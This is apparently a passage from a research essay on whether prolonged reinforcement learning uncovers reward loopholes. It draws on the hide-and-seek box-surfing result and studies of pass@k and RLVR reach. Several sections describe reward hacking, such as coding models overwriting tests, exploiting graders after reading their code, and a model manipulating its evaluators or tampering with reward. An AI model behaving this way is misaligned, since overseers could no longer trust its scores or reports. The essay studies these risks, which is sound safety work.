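The first three premises come directly from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The fourth is an inference from the published curves, and a count of accidental box rides might have given some warning. The conclusion therefore applies to what people usually watch, such as reward and visible strategy, not to every possible measurement.

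A made-up example shows how weak the evidence from a long run without an exploit can be. Suppose half of all runs contain a loophole that training would eventually reach, after between one million and ten billion games, with each tenfold range equally likely. After 100 million games without an exploit, the chance that a loophole is still ahead has fallen from 50% to 33%. Another 100 million such games lower it only to 30%. If nearly all loopholes appeared within 50 million games, 100 million games without an exploit would be very reassuring, but we can't tell from one famous run which assumption is closer to the truth.

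### The stronger claim

A much stronger claim is that enough training will find *any* loophole that increases reward. This claim has some appeal because these networks never give an action zero probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model normally gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. It seems that a long enough run should therefore try everything eventually.

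That doesn't follow, because the probabilities change during training. If each training step includes $n$ attempts, and an exploit has probability $p_t$ per attempt at step $t$, the expected number of times it occurs in $T$ steps is

$$n\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T)$$

This sum can stay small forever. Take 10,000 attempts per step and an exploit that starts at one in ten million:

| What happens to the exploit's probability | When to expect the first occurrence |
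|---|---|
| It stays the same | Around step 1,000 |
| It falls by 1% per step at first, then ever more slowly | Around step 2.2 million |
| It keeps falling by 1% per step | Perhaps never, since the expected total is only 0.1 |

The second row uses $p_t = p_0/(1+0.01t)$, which has the same shape as the decline of a losing behavior in the toy model of surfing. In the third row, the exploit has about a 90% chance of never occurring, however long the run lasts. Even if it occurs once, the model might not retain it, since the next few updates can undo what the model learned.

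Hide-and-seek does not support the strong claim that longer training will reach hidden loopholes. Training in some variants, such as those without walls, ended without box surfing, and nobody knows whether more training would have produced it.

### Learning without an opponent

The seekers faced opponents that kept changing, whereas most language-model training has a fixed objective. This difference matters because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to earn more reward than others. If an attempt earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$. Two teams of similar skill keep each other near $p=0.5$, where the variance is highest. A learner with a fixed set of problems moves toward $p=1$, where every attempt earns the same reward and the variance is zero.

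*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 20 passes over the same roughly 7,500 math problems. During training, the share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Most of the later training therefore went into problems the model had little left to learn from.

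Self-play often keeps rewarding new strategies, whereas a fixed objective can stop doing so. But this protects against loopholes only if ordinary good answers already earn as much as the exploit would. On problems the model can't solve honestly, a cheat still earns more than the model's other answers, and hacking spread most readily on such problems in the coding experiments.

The hiders' behavior also explains less of the timing than the objection implies, because most of the delay before box surfing appeared came after the hiders had created the incentive for it.

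### What a famous case can't tell us

People remember hide-and-seek because its fifth stage was surprising. A team that trained for another 270 million games and found nothing would have had little to publish. No one can therefore estimate from the well-known cases what share of runs with no exploit so far would reach one with more training.

The share of runs that contain a reachable loophole could be small. If it were 1% in the made-up example, 100 million quiet games would halve the risk to about 0.5%. A developer could reasonably feel safe, but mostly because loopholes were rare to begin with.

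Studies that report every run are a better guide to how often exploits occur. SimHack recorded 325 runs with planted loopholes, and Wong and colleagues reported four runs that hacking still didn't dominate after twice as much training. But the loopholes in these experiments were easy to find, so the results don't show how often agents find difficult ones like box surfing.

### Can training take a language model beyond its starting point?

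Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, a language model has already trained on a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, and developers often penalize it for moving far from that starting point. Perhaps reinforcement learning only makes the model's existing behaviors more or less common. If so, longer training wouldn't find a loophole that the original model couldn't find.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, then

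$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In math, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

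Both changes can happen in one run because training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, so it has a 92% chance of solving each one at least once in 256 attempts. Training then raises the success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the second. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 1% to 30%, but the chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%.

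Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school math problems that one original model had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model did not cause the narrowing either, because the researchers removed that penalty for their main training comparison and the narrowing still appeared. When they put a small penalty back, single-attempt success stayed about the same and pass@128 fell a lot.

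### The case for longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier runs were too short. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of tasks that included logic puzzles. They kept a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model but periodically replaced that copy with a newer one, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed without tying it permanently to its starting point. They reported that prolonged training let the model solve problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts.

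Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, later tested its models and several others. They gave each model thousands of attempts at most questions, then counted the questions that only the trained model solved and those that only the original model solved.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
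| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion parameters | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion parameters | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters (math only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Version 2 of ProRL gained 12 more questions than version 1 but also lost 12 more. Of its 48 gains, 39 were outside math. Version 1 kept a lead over the original model on three kinds of puzzle even at the largest number of attempts shown, so training does seem to have somewhat extended the range of problems the model can solve.

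Other large improvements were in reliability. On a difficult graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL succeeded on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts.

Wu and colleagues also followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 training steps. By step 30, it could solve 13 problems from an olympiad set that it couldn't solve at the start, but could no longer solve 22 others. By step 300, those numbers were 5 and 61. On two other benchmarks, the model could solve more problems partway through training than at the start, then fewer by the end. More training can take a system away from solutions it had already reached, and the strong claim about loopholes doesn't account for this.

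### Newer results

The most recent large comparison also finds little new reach. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including ProRL version 2, with the models they had started from. All of the starting models had already learned to write out long chains of reasoning. Yang separated three sources of improvement:

- finishing an answer before the length limit
- being right more often once finished
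- solving problems that the original got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

The third never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and math sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and about five held up after further attempts or a close reading. Models with more training steps had hardly any more new reach (a correlation of 0.13), but these models also differed in data and methods, so the correlation can't show what would happen if one of them trained for longer.

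Chen and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it made more problems unsolvable. Chance probably explains some of these changes, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. But when they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

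Their result also suggests that stopping training early can preserve the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average single-attempt success on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The starting model matters too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretrained models and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school math. When the same models first learned from example solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made them more reliable at what they could already do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that the limit varies with the starting model, the task and the length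 of training.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *KARL* (2026) describes search agents that learned to solve questions their original model had failed in all 16 attempts, and presents this as going beyond that model's abilities. But a model that succeeds 2% of the time would still fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time, so those failures don't establish that the original model lacked the ability. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes from an analysis of models' internals that training changed their outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. Neither result settles whether a model could learn something new in a much longer run.

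### Why the limit offers little protection

Even if reinforcement learning can only amplify what the original model sometimes does, as skeptics argue, longer training could still reach many loopholes. An exploit that the model uses once in 10,000 answers has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts, so a pass@256 test would usually miss it. A training run of 100,000 answers would contain about ten examples.

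Loopholes are also easier to learn than solutions to math problems, because a proof usually helps with one problem, while a command that overwrites the tests may work on every problem in the set. Ten successes on ten different problems can all reinforce the same trick. The studies of math ability may therefore underestimate how well training can amplify a rare exploit.

### Exploits that nobody tries

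The limit is much firmer when the model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. The success rate stayed at zero with all four, even when the researchers trained two of them for about five times as long in case success came late. Every method worked on an easier version, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

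Knowing all the separate steps isn't enough either. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained small language models on tasks that required combining simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest number of worked examples, these models made large gains from reinforcement learning. The seekers were in a similar position before box surfing, since they could already move boxes and climb ramps.

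Training can escape this trap in several ways, each of which could apply to loopholes. One is partial credit. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model puzzles in an invented programming language. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test case it passed, for about 100 steps, before going back to rewarding only complete solutions.

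For another 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. At 768 answers per step, it wrote about 346,000 programs during those 450 steps. This is the closest language-model counterpart to the wait for box surfing, and it had a fixed objective and no opponent. At step 400, the method would have looked like a failure. But the model eventually succeeded only because the partial credit had first brought complete solutions within reach.

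A few examples can also help a model find solutions that it would not reach through reinforcement learning alone. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. When they added a stronger model's solutions to about 20 well-chosen problems in each of three rounds, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models. If a model's training data includes a description of an exploit, that description might similarly help the model find it, even if nobody intended it as a lesson.

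Training can also change a model's behavior when every attempt fails. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on problems with no successes, the method penalized every wrong answer instead of comparing it with the rest of the group. Making those answers less likely leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried. So although training reinforces only what the model samples, behavior outside the sample can still become more common.

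### How far will optimization reach?

Writers on AI risk disagree about how reassuring these limits are. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "nearest unblocked strategy" to describe the worry that a powerful optimizer, when its designers forbid one route to a goal, will take the closest route still open. The seekers' switch from ramps to boxes fits this pattern. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares applies a similar idea to reasoning. He argues that a capable system trained to avoid deceptive thoughts may still reach deception by another route, because deceiving people really would help it achieve its aims.

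Hide-and-seek is relevant to concerns about the strategies a system might find during long training. It provides no evidence that long training gives a system new aims, because the seekers' new strategy served the same reward and nobody tested what they were pursuing. But a loophole that developers miss is a problem even if the system's goal never changes.

In *Appendices*, a supplement to a 2022 essay on AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra considers a very capable model that could get more reward by manipulating the people who evaluate it. Cotra argues that anyone who expects the model not to do this is claiming to understand a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best solution. Cotra adds that once the model tries an exploit, even if only while exploring, the resulting reward can reinforce it, although people might catch and penalize it. Cotra is unsure how often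 a model would try the most blatant exploits, such as tampering with the computers that record its reward.

Other writers emphasize the path that training takes. Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so a high-reward strategy can exist without training producing a system that pursues it. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against predicting what training will produce by counting the possible systems that would score well. They say training strongly favors some of those systems over others, so a bad outcome isn't likely just because many of them are bad.

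One version of the path argument is that a half-learned exploit often earns less reward than no exploit, so training removes it before the model gets good at it. This probably slowed box surfing but didn't prevent it. Wu and Tang's coding models also stopped rewriting tests after early attempts failed, then resumed with a version that worked.

Cotra suggests it would be persuasive if researchers showed that a model has a capability, rewarded it for using that capability, and correctly predicted that it would do some other particular thing instead, many times and in different areas. Qu's experiments come fairly close because they show a specific and predictable way in which gradient descent falls short. The models had the necessary skills, and training rewarded them for combining those skills, but they failed when they never produced a complete solution.

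But it is a shortcoming of models that can find the answer only by chance, and Cotra is concerned with models that can work it out. A seeker could discover surfing only by doing it, whereas a language model can read the code that grades it, reason about where the code might fail and try the most promising idea first, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The chance that such a model tries an exploit depends on how well it understands its situation, so results from small models that search almost at random may greatly underestimate what it would find.
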